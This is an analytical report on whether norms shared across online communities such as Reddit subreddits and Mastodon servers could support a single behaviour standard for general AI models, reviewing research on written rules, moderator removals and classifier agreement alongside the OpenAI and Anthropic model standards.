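# Can norms shared across online communities support one behaviour standard for a general AI model?

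## What a content norm is, and what one standard for a model could mean

Nearly every online community has expectations about what its members may post, and these expectations differ. A forum for grieving parents will not allow some jokes that are acceptable in a forum for amateur comedians. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write for people in settings as different as these. The company that builds a model has to decide what the model will and will not write. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish that decision as a single document.

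Some expectations recur across many communities. Researchers have looked for them in written rules, comments that moderators delete, votes, surveys and tests of software. It is harder to settle whether communities share enough expectations, and of the right kind, to support one document for one model that everybody uses. The answer depends a good deal on what "one document" means.

### Norms, rules and moderators

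A content norm is a social norm about what may or may not be said or posted in a group, whether or not anyone has written it down. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) describes social norms as standards that the members of a group understand and that guide behaviour without the force of law. Other members penalise those who break them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes the penalties part of the definition, calling a behaviour normative when people have an established habit of approving of it or of disapproving of its opposite. The two definitions cover mostly the same things, but they suggest different research. Researchers can ask members about the standards they understand, but to study habits of approval and disapproval they have to watch what happens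 when somebody breaks a norm.

A written rule is a norm that a community or platform has published as text. The line between written and unwritten norms is loose, since moderators sometimes enforce a norm quietly before posting it as a rule. Some norms are hard to put into words at all. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise a breach at once, but they have no agreed sentence that states the rule. A similar norm on forums is when a running joke has gone on too long. Published rules are easy to copy into a rulebook for a model, but norms like these are very hard to include.

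Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a website that had over a million communities in 2018. These communities are called subreddits, and their names begin with "r/", as in r/science or r/standingcats. Any user can start one. Volunteer moderators, usually regulars of the subreddit, remove posts and comments that break its norms, often with the help of a program that searches for listed words. Members vote comments up or down, which determines how prominently the site displays them. Every subreddit is also expected to follow Reddit's own policies on content and harassment. Reddit therefore already combines a few sitewide rules with local rules for each subreddit.

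Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits, and introduced names for three kinds of norm based on how widely moderators enforce them. Moderators enforce macro norms in nearly all the communities in a study, meso norms in a group of communities but not in most others, and micro norms in a single community.

Psychologists call a common practice a descriptive norm and an approved one an injunctive norm. The two can differ. On a gaming forum, for example, nine comments in ten might contain swearing even though most members would prefer less of it. A researcher who counted comments would conclude that swearing is normal there, while one who surveyed members would conclude that it is unwelcome. Removals and votes fall somewhere between these two measures. A removal records the disapproval of one moderator, who may not share the members'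 views, and votes record the opinions of only those who chose to vote.

The same gap exists in a language model. Leibo and colleagues point out that today's most powerful systems all learned by imitating human language on a vast scale. Imitation gives a model a good record of what people write, but it does not by itself show what people would approve of a machine writing to them. For that, the model's builders need another source of guidance.

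### What a behaviour standard is

A behaviour standard, or content policy, is a set of rules for what a language model should and should not produce. On one view, a chatbot in effect moderates its own output. OpenAI has published versions of its standard, the Model Spec, since 2024, and Anthropic calls its standard a constitution. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies warn that their models do not fully meet it. An objectionable answer may therefore result from a bad rule or from the model's failure to follow a good one.

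Such a document contains two main kinds of rules. One is the fixed limit, which no customer or user can switch off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the strictest of these "root" rules, and most of them are prohibitions, for instance on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or cause direct physical harm. Anthropic calls its strictest rules "hard constraints", and Fortune (2026) cites the one that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. OpenAI also has rules that it may vary by product or by the user's age but its customers may not, so these look just as fixed to customers.

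A default is what a model does unless the customer (a business or programmer who builds a product on the model) or the user of that product tells it otherwise. Some defaults change only on an explicit instruction, while others change with context. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares a request for help with a bomb to a request to be "roasted", or comically insulted. A fixed limit rules out help with the bomb, but the request for a roast overrides a default against abuse because the person being insulted has asked for it.

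Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), works in much the same way. It allows a customer with a fiction-writing product to switch on depictions of violence, though the model may still hold back if the user appears to be a child. A customer may also narrow the defaults, for example by keeping the model to the subject of the product, and users can make further adjustments within the limits the customer sets. The document does not turn everything into a fixed rule because, although clear rules are predictable and violations are easy to see, rules work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. It therefore favours rules mainly where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgement is unreliable, or where allowing exceptions would invite manipulation.

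OpenAI revised its standard again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority between OpenAI, customers and users "fundamentally unchanged". One addition, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), is a principle on following the relevant social norms. Applying that principle requires someone to decide whose norms are relevant when people disagree.

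### Four things that "one standard" can mean

The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, of OpenAI's model behaviour team, has said no single set of standards for a model's behaviour could be one that "everyone in the world will love". Few people would disagree, but a standard built on community norms need not be one that everyone loves. People who hope to build one may have any of four different policies in mind.

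Under a unanimity policy, the model refuses only what every community forbids. Under a veto policy, it refuses anything that at least one community forbids. Under a majority policy, it refuses each kind of content that more communities forbid than allow. All three produce a single list of forbidden content that applies everywhere. A conditional standard is also a single written policy, but whether it forbids a given piece of content depends on the setting in which the model works.

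An invented example shows how far apart these policies can land. Five imaginary communities judge five kinds of content, which makes 25 verdicts.

| | Support group | Joking-insults forum | Science question forum | Adult fiction forum | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Racial slurs used as insults | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
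| Crude joking insults | forbids | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Explicit fiction | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Unsourced anecdotes | allows | allows | forbids | allows | allows |

The unanimity policy forbids threats and slurs and allows the other three kinds of content. It gets 8 of the 25 verdicts wrong, because three communities forbid joking insults, four forbid explicit fiction and one forbids anecdotes. The veto policy forbids all five kinds and gets 7 wrong, because two communities allow joking insults, one allows explicit fiction and four allow anecdotes. The majority policy forbids everything except anecdotes and gets 4 wrong. A conditional standard gets none wrong, provided the model always has correct information about which community it is working in.

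The unanimity and veto policies have similar error totals, but unanimity errs only by letting through content that a community does not want, while the veto errs only by withholding content that a community is happy to have. Someone who thinks a needless refusal is a small matter will therefore prefer the veto, but someone who thinks refusals are how a cautious company fails its users will not. Askell and colleagues firmly hold the second view, writing that an unhelpful answer is never "trivially 'safe'".

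Four errors is also the fewest any single list can make here. For each kind of content, a uniform rule must go against either the communities that forbid it or those that allow it, so it makes the fewest errors when it follows the larger group. The smaller group has two communities on joking insults, one on explicit fiction and one on anecdotes, which gives four errors. They are unevenly spread. The majority policy matches every verdict of the support group and the general chat, but contradicts two of the fiction forum's five, including one on the content the forum exists for. A policy can have a low average error rate even when most of its errors fall on one community.

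The arithmetic could mislead in two ways. It counts every wrong verdict as equally bad, although letting a threat through is surely worse than letting an anecdote through. It also depends on how finely the table divides content. If the table listed ten kinds of threat instead of one, and all five communities forbade all ten, the majority policy would still make 4 errors, but out of 70 verdicts. Its error rate would drop from 16% to under 6%, even though no community had changed its norms. Real measurements of overlap have the same problem.

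The conditional standard gets a perfect score only if the model can tell apart the settings whose verdicts differ. If it mistakes the science and fiction forums for each other, it gets 6 verdicts wrong, three in each forum, because the two disagree on three kinds of content. That is worse than the majority policy. Mistaking the support group for the general chat causes no errors, because their verdicts are identical.

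That information is often missing. OpenAI notes that when a customer's software calls the model directly, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate human user. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. The model cannot check the claim. They think it should answer if nothing in the context makes the claim implausible, but they concede that an answer could harm someone at risk. A conditional standard therefore needs a default for when the setting is unclear, and in the invented example the majority list would be an obvious candidate.

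A policy that only looked up each forum's verdicts and repeated them would arguably be five local standards rather than one. A conditional standard has a better claim to being a single standard when it also contains limits that hold in every setting, as the limits on threats and slurs do here, and gives a reason for the variation, such as whether the person who receives an insult has agreed to it. By that test, both published documents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, are conditional standards.

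### Agreement and justification

The example also mixes two questions that are better kept separate. How much communities agree is a question of fact, which researchers can answer by counting once they have chosen what to count. Whether agreement would justify a policy for a model is a question about values, so counting alone cannot answer it.

Agreement among communities is not enough to justify a rule for a model, and it is not always necessary. If all five forums also forbade complaints about their moderators, that would be a poor reason for a language model to refuse to help a user write such a complaint. None of the forums has a rule about instructions for making a nerve agent, because nobody there has ever asked for them. A model's fixed limit on the subject rests on the harm the instructions could do, so it doesn't depend on what the forums think. Agreement may still help justify a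 rule, especially in the many less clear-cut cases where, as OpenAI puts it, "there is no one morally correct answer".

Part of the evidence on the factual question comes from classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort content into classes such as "removed" and "kept". Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier sorts correctly. It means little without a baseline, the score of some trivial method. For example, if moderators remove 5 comments in 100, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators removed) with recall (the share of removed comments that the program flagged) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It also needs a baseline, because flagging every comment in a sample split evenly between removed and kept gives an F1 of about 67%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating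 characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen kept one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect sorting gives 100%.

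## What communities write in their rules

Written rules are the easiest content norms to collect because communities publish them. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) compiled one of the largest collections for *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* to find out which subreddits had rules, what the rules were about, and how similar they were.

### Rules on Reddit

Fiesler and colleagues studied two samples of subreddits. The smaller was 1,000 subreddits drawn at random from the 10,000 most active in November 2016. Researchers copied out their rules by hand and found that only 523 had any, with 3,789 rules in total, or about seven each. The larger sample covered 100,000 subreddits in April 2017, too many to read, so a classifier trained on the smaller sample predicted which of them had rules. It predicted that 23,752 did, just under a quarter. The share is probably lower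 because tiny or nearly inactive communities make up much more of the larger sample.

The researchers sorted the rules into 24 types, and one rule could belong to several. A few types are too broad to be of much use. For example, 97% of the subreddits with rules had one about content or behaviour. The table gives the hand-coded counts for some of the narrower types.

| Rule type | Subreddits with such a rule (of 1,000) | Share of the 523 with any rules |
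|---|---|---|
| Format of posts | 237 | 45% |
| Personality (for example "be civil") | 210 | 40% |
| Off-topic posts | 205 | 39% |
| Links and outside content | 195 | 37% |
| Sexual or otherwise explicit content | 141 | 27% |
| Advertising | 134 | 26% |
| Harassment | 127 | 24% |
| Spam | 123 | 24% |
| Hate speech | 105 | 20% |
| Posting private information | 82 | 16% |

None of these types appears in even half of the subreddits that have rules. A majority policy that counted only written rules and treated silence as permission would therefore allow both harassment and hate speech, which is absurd. Each invented forum in the previous section had a position on every kind of content, but real communities write rules about only a few.

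A subreddit may have no written rule against a behaviour for several reasons. Reddit's content policy already forbids harassment, incitement to violence and posting private information everywhere on the site, so moderators may see no reason to repeat those bans. They may also think a rule is too obvious to write down, or may never have had the problem. It is hard to tell from the rule texts which reason applies, since only 164 of the 100,000 subreddit descriptions mention a content policy or terms of service.

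The rules moderators write depend a good deal on the subject of the subreddit. An extreme case is r/otterable, which has the rule "Your post must contain otters." Among art subreddits, 85% had a rule on format and 56% had one on copyright. Entertainment subreddits were the most likely to forbid spoilers, and politics subreddits were the most likely to have a rule on hate speech (67%). The sample included only 17 politics subreddits, and Fiesler and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from these percentages. Still, the number of subscribers or moderators did not predict which types of rule a subreddit had.

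The classifier's figures for the larger sample need more caution. It found hate speech rules in 1.6% of subreddits with rules, compared with 20% in the hand-coded sample, while the share with rules that forbid something rose from 85% to 99%. Some of the drop in hate speech rules may be real, because they were more common in the more popular subreddits. But a classifier trained on few examples of a rare rule type will often miss it, and will tend to overuse the most common label in its training data. The hand-coded figures are the better guide, although they are now ten years old and cover only English-language communities.

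Fiesler and colleagues conclude that Reddit has "a core set of shared values" but that the rules of individual subreddits depend on context. The second claim has stronger support. For the first, they rely largely on Reddiquette, a list of 56 guidelines that Reddit users wrote for the whole site. Most of the rule types found in subreddits have a counterpart there, but a list that long was likely to touch on most topics anyway. Fiesler and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell whether users wrote up what subreddits already expected or moderators picked rules from the list.

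### Mastodon and the large platforms

All subreddits are subject to one company's policy, which could by itself make their rules similar. That explanation doesn't apply to Mastodon, a social network of thousands of separate servers, each run by its own administrator, usually a volunteer. Members of different servers can read and reply to one another's posts, but an administrator who dislikes the conduct on another server can block it.

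In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) gathered 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers in August 2024. They machine-translated the roughly one third that were not in English, then used a language model to sort all the rules into 19 topics. The model matched human labels 76% of the time, which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not small differences.

Hate speech was the most common topic, at 18%, followed by harassment at 12% and illegal content at 10%. The same three topics led on both small and large servers, and Muralidharan and colleagues call them "a shared normative floor". Their table presents these figures as percentages of servers, but the 19 figures add up to 100, so they are more likely to be shares of all the topic labels. If so, they show what Mastodon rules are mostly about, but not how many servers forbid hate speech.

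In a rough comparison, hate speech and harassment make up about 9% of labels on Reddit, excluding Fiesler and colleagues' four broadest types, and about 30% on Mastodon. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because the two teams used different lists of topics, and one relied on people while the other used a language model. But the gap is large, and *Mastodon Rules* (Nicholson, Keegan and Fiesler, 2023) similarly found that rules on the most popular servers often focus particularly on harassment and hate.

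The subject of a Mastodon server also made little difference to its mix of rules, whereas on Reddit it mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. One likely reason is that a subreddit is for discussing one subject and so needs rules about format and relevance, while a Mastodon server is also its members' home on a general social network. Members of a server for amateur musicians may talk about whatever they like. People also ask general-purpose language models about everything, so Mastodon is arguably the closer comparison.

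For every tenfold increase in users, servers had on average 34% more rules, and their rules covered 23% more topics. A server of fifty people with no rule on misinformation may never have needed one. The lack of a rule is therefore especially weak evidence that a small community permits the behaviour.

Communities that have rules on the same topic can also disagree about what to allow. Explicit content is the fourth most common topic in Mastodon servers' rules, but the appendix to *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) describes servers that forbid it, servers that allow it behind a warning, and servers devoted to it. A count of topics would not distinguish between these three kinds of server. A behaviour standard has to state what is allowed. A company that knew only that communities everywhere have rules about explicit material would know that it needs a policy on the subject,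 but not what the policy should be.

The published guidelines of large commercial platforms show wide agreement or wide disagreement, depending on how finely the researcher divides them. *SoK* (2022), a review of content moderation, compares platforms including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Gab. All of them forbid defamation, fraud, impersonation, spam, publishing people's private information, and promoting terrorism or violent extremism. All but Twitter and Rumble also prohibit automated posting. However, at least nine of the platforms allow some nudity.

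Jiang, Middler and colleagues used finer categories in *Characterizing Community Guidelines on Social Media Platforms* (2020). They counted 66 types of rule in the guidelines of 11 major platforms and found "great variability" in which platforms covered which types. Platforms can differ in these specific rules and still agree on broader ones. For example, two platforms can both forbid violent extremism while only one has a separate rule about praising a past attack.

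Platforms may define the same category differently. *Detecting Harmful Content On Online Platforms* (2021) finds "a lot of overlap, but also some differences" among the biggest companies' policies, and notes that each platform has its own definition of abusive language. The categories in the unanimous list also seem likely to cause trouble for almost any business that hosts strangers' posts. Fraud and defamation can lead to lawsuits, and spam drives users away. The companies may be responding to the same laws and commercial pressures, so their agreement is weak evidence of what users think.

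### Why communities end up with the same rules

Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, tested whether communities have similar rules because they have had similar problems. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 40 community leaders who had chosen their communities' rules: 9 from subreddits, 14 from wikis on Fandom (a site where fans document films, games and the like), and 17 from the Fediverse, the network of independent servers that includes Mastodon. They sought out communities whose rules resembled those of others.

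Leaders wrote many rules to solve practical problems: they wanted to keep out spam, protect members from abuse and hold articles to a standard. But most didn't write their first rules from scratch, and instead looked for other communities' rules to use as a template. One Fediverse administrator, a lawyer, compared this to drafting a contract, where the sensible first step is to see how others have done it. Templates let a new community learn from others' experience of problems it has not yet had.

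Some Fediverse administrators went further, copying another server's entire list and never changing it. The usual source was mastodon.social, the largest server, which Mastodon's own developer runs. One administrator thought that anyone copying rules "might as well go right from the source". Another noticed that many servers referred to the same list, which made it seem even safer. Administrators also used recognisable rules to show other administrators, who could cut them off, that somebody responsible was in charge. Some signed up to a shared covenant on moderation for the same purpose.

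This makes the agreement on Mastodon harder to interpret. If 500 servers forbid hate speech because they copied one list, their rules are not evidence of 500 independent judgments that hate speech does harm. Muralidharan and colleagues checked whether repetition was distorting their results, but they removed near-duplicates only within each server's list, not between servers. They also left mastodon.social out of the sample, but its rules may still appear many times in other servers' lists.

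The agreement still has some value even when rules are copied. People learn most of their norms from others, including the norm against theft, and don't think less of them for that reason. An administrator who copies a list is willing to publish it and has presumably read it. One who used the mastodon.social rules said they had made sense. The harder case is an administrator who posts a rule only to avoid being cut off, and the interviews cannot show how common that is. Kiene and colleagues say that their sample is not representative, and they interviewed only leaders.

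On Reddit, by contrast, none of the subreddit leaders described copying rules purely to look legitimate. That fits Fiesler and colleagues' finding that only 3% of the hand-collected rules appeared word for word on more than one subreddit. A search for identical wording misses rules that moderators copied and rephrased, so the true amount of borrowing must be higher. Even so, similar rules are probably somewhat better evidence of separate decisions on Reddit than on Mastodon, at least where Reddit's sitewide policy does not already cover the matter.

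Subreddit and wiki leaders more often used rules to set their communities apart. One moderator ran two question-and-answer subreddits, one with strict rules to create a "rigorous environment" and another meant to be "as open as humanly possible". The moderator wanted the second because it differed from the first. The leader of a comic-book wiki barred fan fiction from its forum and complained that newcomers from a more permissive wiki expected the same freedom. More discussion would not resolve differences like these, and members of both subreddits would lose something if the two had to share one list of rules.

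On the Fediverse, too, one administrator adopted strict rules on discrimination partly to "signpost" to outsiders that the server was no place for "free speech warriors". Such a rule is meant to influence who joins as well as what members post, and it may do so very effectively even if it hardly ever leads to a removal.

### What a written rule leaves open

Rules also change, which a collection made in one month can't show. Muralidharan and colleagues recovered old versions of the rules for 60 Mastodon servers and found that 19% had changed them between October 2022 and January 2023, when users were leaving Twitter in large numbers, and 10% over the following year. They warn against reading much into so small a group. Leaders on Reddit told Kiene and colleagues that one subreddit began gathering all posts on a sudden big story into a single thread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another, devoted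 to a television series, lost activity after the show ended, and its moderators debated whether to relax their rules to allow fan fiction and memes. They considered this because the community needed posts, not because anyone had concluded that memes were morally better than before.

New technology also produces new rules. None of the 24 types that Fiesler and colleagues drew up from rules collected in 2016 covers AI-generated text or pictures. Subreddits later adopted enough rules on the subject for *AI Rules?* (2024) to classify them. Nearly all (97%) restrict something, but the concerns vary. Low-quality content is a concern in 28% of the rules and copyright in 16%. Two subreddits may therefore both forbid AI-generated pictures, one because they are dull and the other because they might infringe an artist's rights. Better pictures would give only the first a reason to drop its rule.

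The wording of a rule can hide even larger differences. Fiesler and colleagues put "be civil" and "don't be a dick" into the same type, and 40% of the subreddits with rules had a rule of this type. That figure may mean little, because communities can apply the same words differently. For example, a support group for bereaved parents and a forum for joking insults might both post the rule "be civil". If a member of each uploads a photograph and somebody replies with a joke about the person's nose, the joke is cruel and clearly breaks the rule in the support group, but it is what the member of the insults forum wanted. The forum's rule might forbid only insulting people who never asked for it, or continuing after they have asked others to stop. Anyone comparing the two written rules would record perfect agreement, yet the words "be civil" alone would not be enough to determine whether a language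 model should write the joke.

A community with no written rules may still enforce norms, and a community's written rules can come to differ from the norms it enforces. A subreddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that the team sometimes finds that its rules no longer match what it has been enforcing, and then rewrites them to fit.

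## What moderators remove

Moderators' removals show what a community did about particular comments, whether or not it had a written rule. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used them to identify the norms that the 100 subreddits they studied share. Their list of eight macro norms is an obvious candidate for the core of a shared standard, and other researchers have since reused both the list and the data.

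### From deleted comments to a list of norms

Reddit blanks out a comment once a moderator removes it, so the researchers had to save comments beforehand. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they recorded new comments as people posted them, then checked 24 hours later whether each one was still there. Reddit labels moderators' removals differently from authors' own deletions, so the researchers could exclude the deletions. They also excluded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove a whole conversation along with the comment that caused the trouble.

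That left removals from 41,097 subreddits, most of which had fewer than ten. The researchers kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, which gave them 2.8 million comments. This choice favours big and quarrelsome communities. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, contributed the most, with 184,168 removals.

Such a collection cannot show directly whether two subreddits share a norm, because their moderators judged different comments. If r/science removes a joke about vaccines and r/nba removes an insult to a referee, nobody knows whether either would have removed the other's comment. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, using comments they had removed and an equal number they had left up. Then they ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments. This produced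 280 million predictions, nearly all about comments that the subreddit's moderators had never seen.

The classifiers had a mean F1 of 71.4% on comments from their own subreddits. Flagging every comment would have scored about 67%, but the gap understates what the classifiers had learned. On a balanced sample, flagging everything gets half the comments wrong, while a classifier with precision and recall both at 71.4% gets about 29% wrong. That is still a high error rate, and it applies only to comments from the classifiers' own subreddits. The study needed predictions for comments from other subreddits, for which there was no record of the right answer.

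A clustering program then grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. It produced six clusters of between 3 and 43 subreddits, and left r/AskReddit, r/askscience, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs on their own. For the macro norms, the researchers took comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers had flagged. For the meso norms, they divided the share of classifiers inside a cluster that flagged a comment by the share outside it, and took the comments with the top 1% of ratios. For example, if all three classifiers in a cluster flag a comment and 10 of the other 97 do, the ratio is about 10. They found micro norms the same way, treating each of the four solitary subreddits as a cluster of one.

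The last step was to infer norms from the comments. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, sorted each set of comments into ten topics. Three researchers read ten comments from each topic, independently wrote down the norm the comments seemed to break, and then resolved their disagreements. They discarded 32 of the 100 topics because they could not identify a norm for them.

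| Level | Norms | Examples of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech; misogynistic slurs; personal attacks; links to pornography; opposing views about Donald Trump; abuse or criticism of moderators; attacks on Reddit; telling people they are too sensitive |
| Meso | 21 | Jokes; personal anecdotes; comments that only say thanks; promotional spam; "mansplaining"; hostility to Muslims and immigrants |
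| Micro | 15 | High-school science theories (r/askscience); references to films and television (r/AskReddit); guesses at people's motives (r/BlackPeopleTwitter); arguing with the person who posted (r/creepyPMs) |

The macro row lists all eight norms. Some would fit in any company's policy for a language model, but others clearly would not. The ban on complaints about moderators, which this report used earlier as an invented example of a norm that communities share and a model should ignore, is real.

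### How much the classifiers' agreement proves

Chance cannot explain the agreement among classifiers behind the macro norms. If each of 100 classifiers flagged half of all comments at random, at least 96 would flag a given comment about 3 times in 10²⁴. Classifiers may flag more than half of all removed comments, but even if each flagged 70% of them at random, at least 96 would flag a given comment only about 5 times in 100 billion. At that rate, chance would be unlikely to produce even one such case among the study's 2.8 million comments.

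The 100 classifiers' predictions were not independent, though. The classifiers were the same kind of program with the same settings, and the removed comments each was trained on contained many of the same insults. Each classifier represents a comment by averaging numbers for its words and short phrases, so a single slur in a short comment can shift all 100 predictions in the same direction.

A classifier will learn to react to a slur only if the slur is more common among the comments its subreddit removed than among those it kept. When nearly all the classifiers react to a comment containing a slur, it is fair to infer that many teams of moderators remove slurs, but much less safe to infer that they would all remove that particular comment, because its author may be quoting the slur to report it.

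In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) tested how reliably agreement among classifiers indicates a norm violation. They trained new classifiers on the same removed comments for 97 of the subreddits, since r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/soccerstreams no longer existed. One of the researchers then read 200 comments that at least 90 of the 97 classifiers had flagged, and found that only 28% broke any macro norm. Among comments that 85 to 89 classifiers had flagged, the figure was 12%. The original list of macro norms probably rests on better examples, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues applied their threshold only to comments that moderators had removed, while the later sample also included comments they had left up. Still, the later results show that nearly all the classifiers can flag a comment that breaks no macro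 norm.

This makes a discrepancy over the threshold more important. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) list essentially the same eight norms and attribute them to the earlier work, but give the threshold as 85 classifiers instead of 96. If they tried both thresholds and got the same list, the list is more robust than it appears. If one number is a mistake, the norms may rest on much looser agreement than the 2018 paper describes. The 2019 paper also released over 40,000 removed comments, each labelled with the macro norm it broke. Nobody read these comments individually. The program chose the 5,000 that best fitted each topic, so a moderation tool trained on the labels would learn to detect whatever the topic model grouped under a norm such as personal attacks.

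Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, reanalysed the 2018 data to find out which words affected the classifiers' predictions. They trained another kind of classifier, one per subreddit, that can score a single word or phrase between 0 and 1. A score near 0.5 means the phrase is weak evidence of whether moderators removed the comment, and a score near 1 means it is strong evidence that they did.

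To test the norm against abusing and criticising moderators, they had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without blame or criticism. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. The artificial comments may have read oddly, but the real ones followed a similar pattern. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". That share overstates how often moderators remove such comments, because the data was designed so that half of all comments in it were removed ones. If moderators normally remove about 5% of comments, as Kim and colleagues estimate, a 90% share in the balanced data corresponds to a real removal rate of about a third. Moderators in those subreddits were still far more likely to remove a comment if it mentioned them, but the classifiers applied something close to a ban on the word.

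The macro norm about Donald Trump has a similar problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues describe the violation as expressing "opposing" political views, and note that which views count as opposing depends on the subreddit. Supporters of Trump and supporters of Hillary Clinton may both remove their opponents' comments, but they would disagree about which comments to remove. The paper's one example is a profane insult to Trump supporters, which most moderators could have removed as a personal attack. In non-political subreddits, some moderators probably just wanted to keep the subject out. According to Kim and colleagues, the word "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history, but only 0.58 in r/politics. A model that followed this norm literally would have to avoid discussing Trump, even in questions about his presidency.

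Personal attacks are a better candidate for a shared norm, at least in their crudest form. When Kim and colleagues grouped offensive phrases by how subreddits scored them, direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 and obscene commands averaged 0.81. Dismissive phrases, such as calling something stupid, averaged 0.71. Phrases that undermine a person's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56, barely more than an uninformative phrase. As a local exception, one of the subreddits they examined was unusually tolerant of personal advice, possibly because its purpose was giving advice. Communities seem to agree strongly about the worst insults and less about milder ones, so "personal attacks" on a list of shared norms covers much that they do not agree about.

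### Norms that look local

Identifying a meso norm requires predicting both that moderators inside a cluster would remove a comment and that moderators outside it would tolerate it, and some of the results are hard to believe. The cluster of 43 subreddits supposedly has norms against talking about guns, expressing disagreement, and talking about romantic relationships and sex, although r/relationships and r/sex are members. The example for disagreement is a polite comment in which the writer begins by saying they see the other person's point.

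The levels also overlap. Comments that only say thanks broke a norm in two clusters, which contain 21 subreddits in total. The paper also lists this norm as a micro norm of r/AskReddit and r/askscience, so it applies in 23 of the 100 subreddits. Norms against citing Wikipedia, giving a personal reaction and telling a personal anecdote also appear both as cluster norms and as micro norms. Treating each of the 15 micro norms as unique to one community would therefore exaggerate how much the communities differ.

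Some local norms are real. For instance, r/askscience has a published rule against personal anecdotes, which the method also identified as a violation there. Kim and colleagues also tested classifiers on actual removals instead of hypothetical ones. Classifiers trained on a single subreddit's comments averaged an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for one classifier trained on comments from 60 subreddits together. A single classifier therefore captures much of what moderators do, but performs less well because it does not account for where a comment appeared.

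Those scores may be slightly inflated. The removed comments came from a ten-month period, but the kept comments came only from around October and November 2016, so a classifier could gain by recognising topics from those weeks. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) ran into a similar problem. It paired removed posts from nine of the subreddits with a fresh collection of kept posts, then had to rebuild that collection after an audit found what it calls an "era leak", presumably meaning that a post's date could reveal whether it had been removed.

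For a language model, the most consequential meso norm is the one against hostility to Muslims and immigrants. This norm and the one against mocking religion and nationality appeared in only one cluster, made up of r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that most of Reddit does not treat either behaviour as a violation. If they are right, a model that refused only what nearly all the communities remove would decline to write a racist slur but would write that immigrants are rubbish.

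However, the method may have missed a wider norm. The example comments are sarcastic and contain no slurs, and a program that averages words is bad at detecting sarcasm. Also, if 60 subreddits scattered across several clusters removed hostile comments about immigrants, that would be well short of the 96 needed for a macro norm and might not stand out in any one cluster. The predictions therefore can't show whether Reddit's moderators agreed more about this than the table suggests.

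A change of definition made one norm appear more widely shared, without any new evidence about what moderators do. When Park and colleagues adapted the eight macro norms, they widened "hate speech that is racist or homophobic" to "bigotry", which includes hate speech against religious groups, to fit the comments they were reading. As a result, a norm against hostility to Muslims belongs to three subreddits in the original paper but is part of a nearly universal norm in theirs.

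### Most violations stay up

Park and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how many comments break macro norms but stay up. They ran the classifiers on 5,000 comments that moderators had left up in each of the 97 subreddits. To miss as few violations as possible this time, they flagged any comment that at least 80 classifiers picked out. Crowd workers who had passed a test on the eight norms then read a sample of the flagged comments, with three workers reading each one.

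Their figures for r/videos show how the estimate works. In one run, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the comments, and judging by the workers' verdicts, about 20% of those were real violations. The researchers also read unflagged comments and found that about 1% broke a norm. Violations therefore made up about 5.75% of the comments left up (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01), close to the published estimate of 5.95%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with resampled data to measure the uncertainty.

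Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016–17 broke a macro norm (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%). In a smaller sample from December 2020, the figure was 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%). The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures, 6.39% and 4.44%. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

The 2018 study used each classifier to predict whether moderators would remove a comment if somebody posted it in their subreddit. But 19 in 20 violations of macro norms stayed up in 2016, so the correct prediction for a typical violation was that moderators would leave it up. The classifiers could only detect whether a comment looked more like those that moderators remove than like those they leave. That may be a decent measure of disapproval, but it is a poor forecast of whether moderators will remove the comment.

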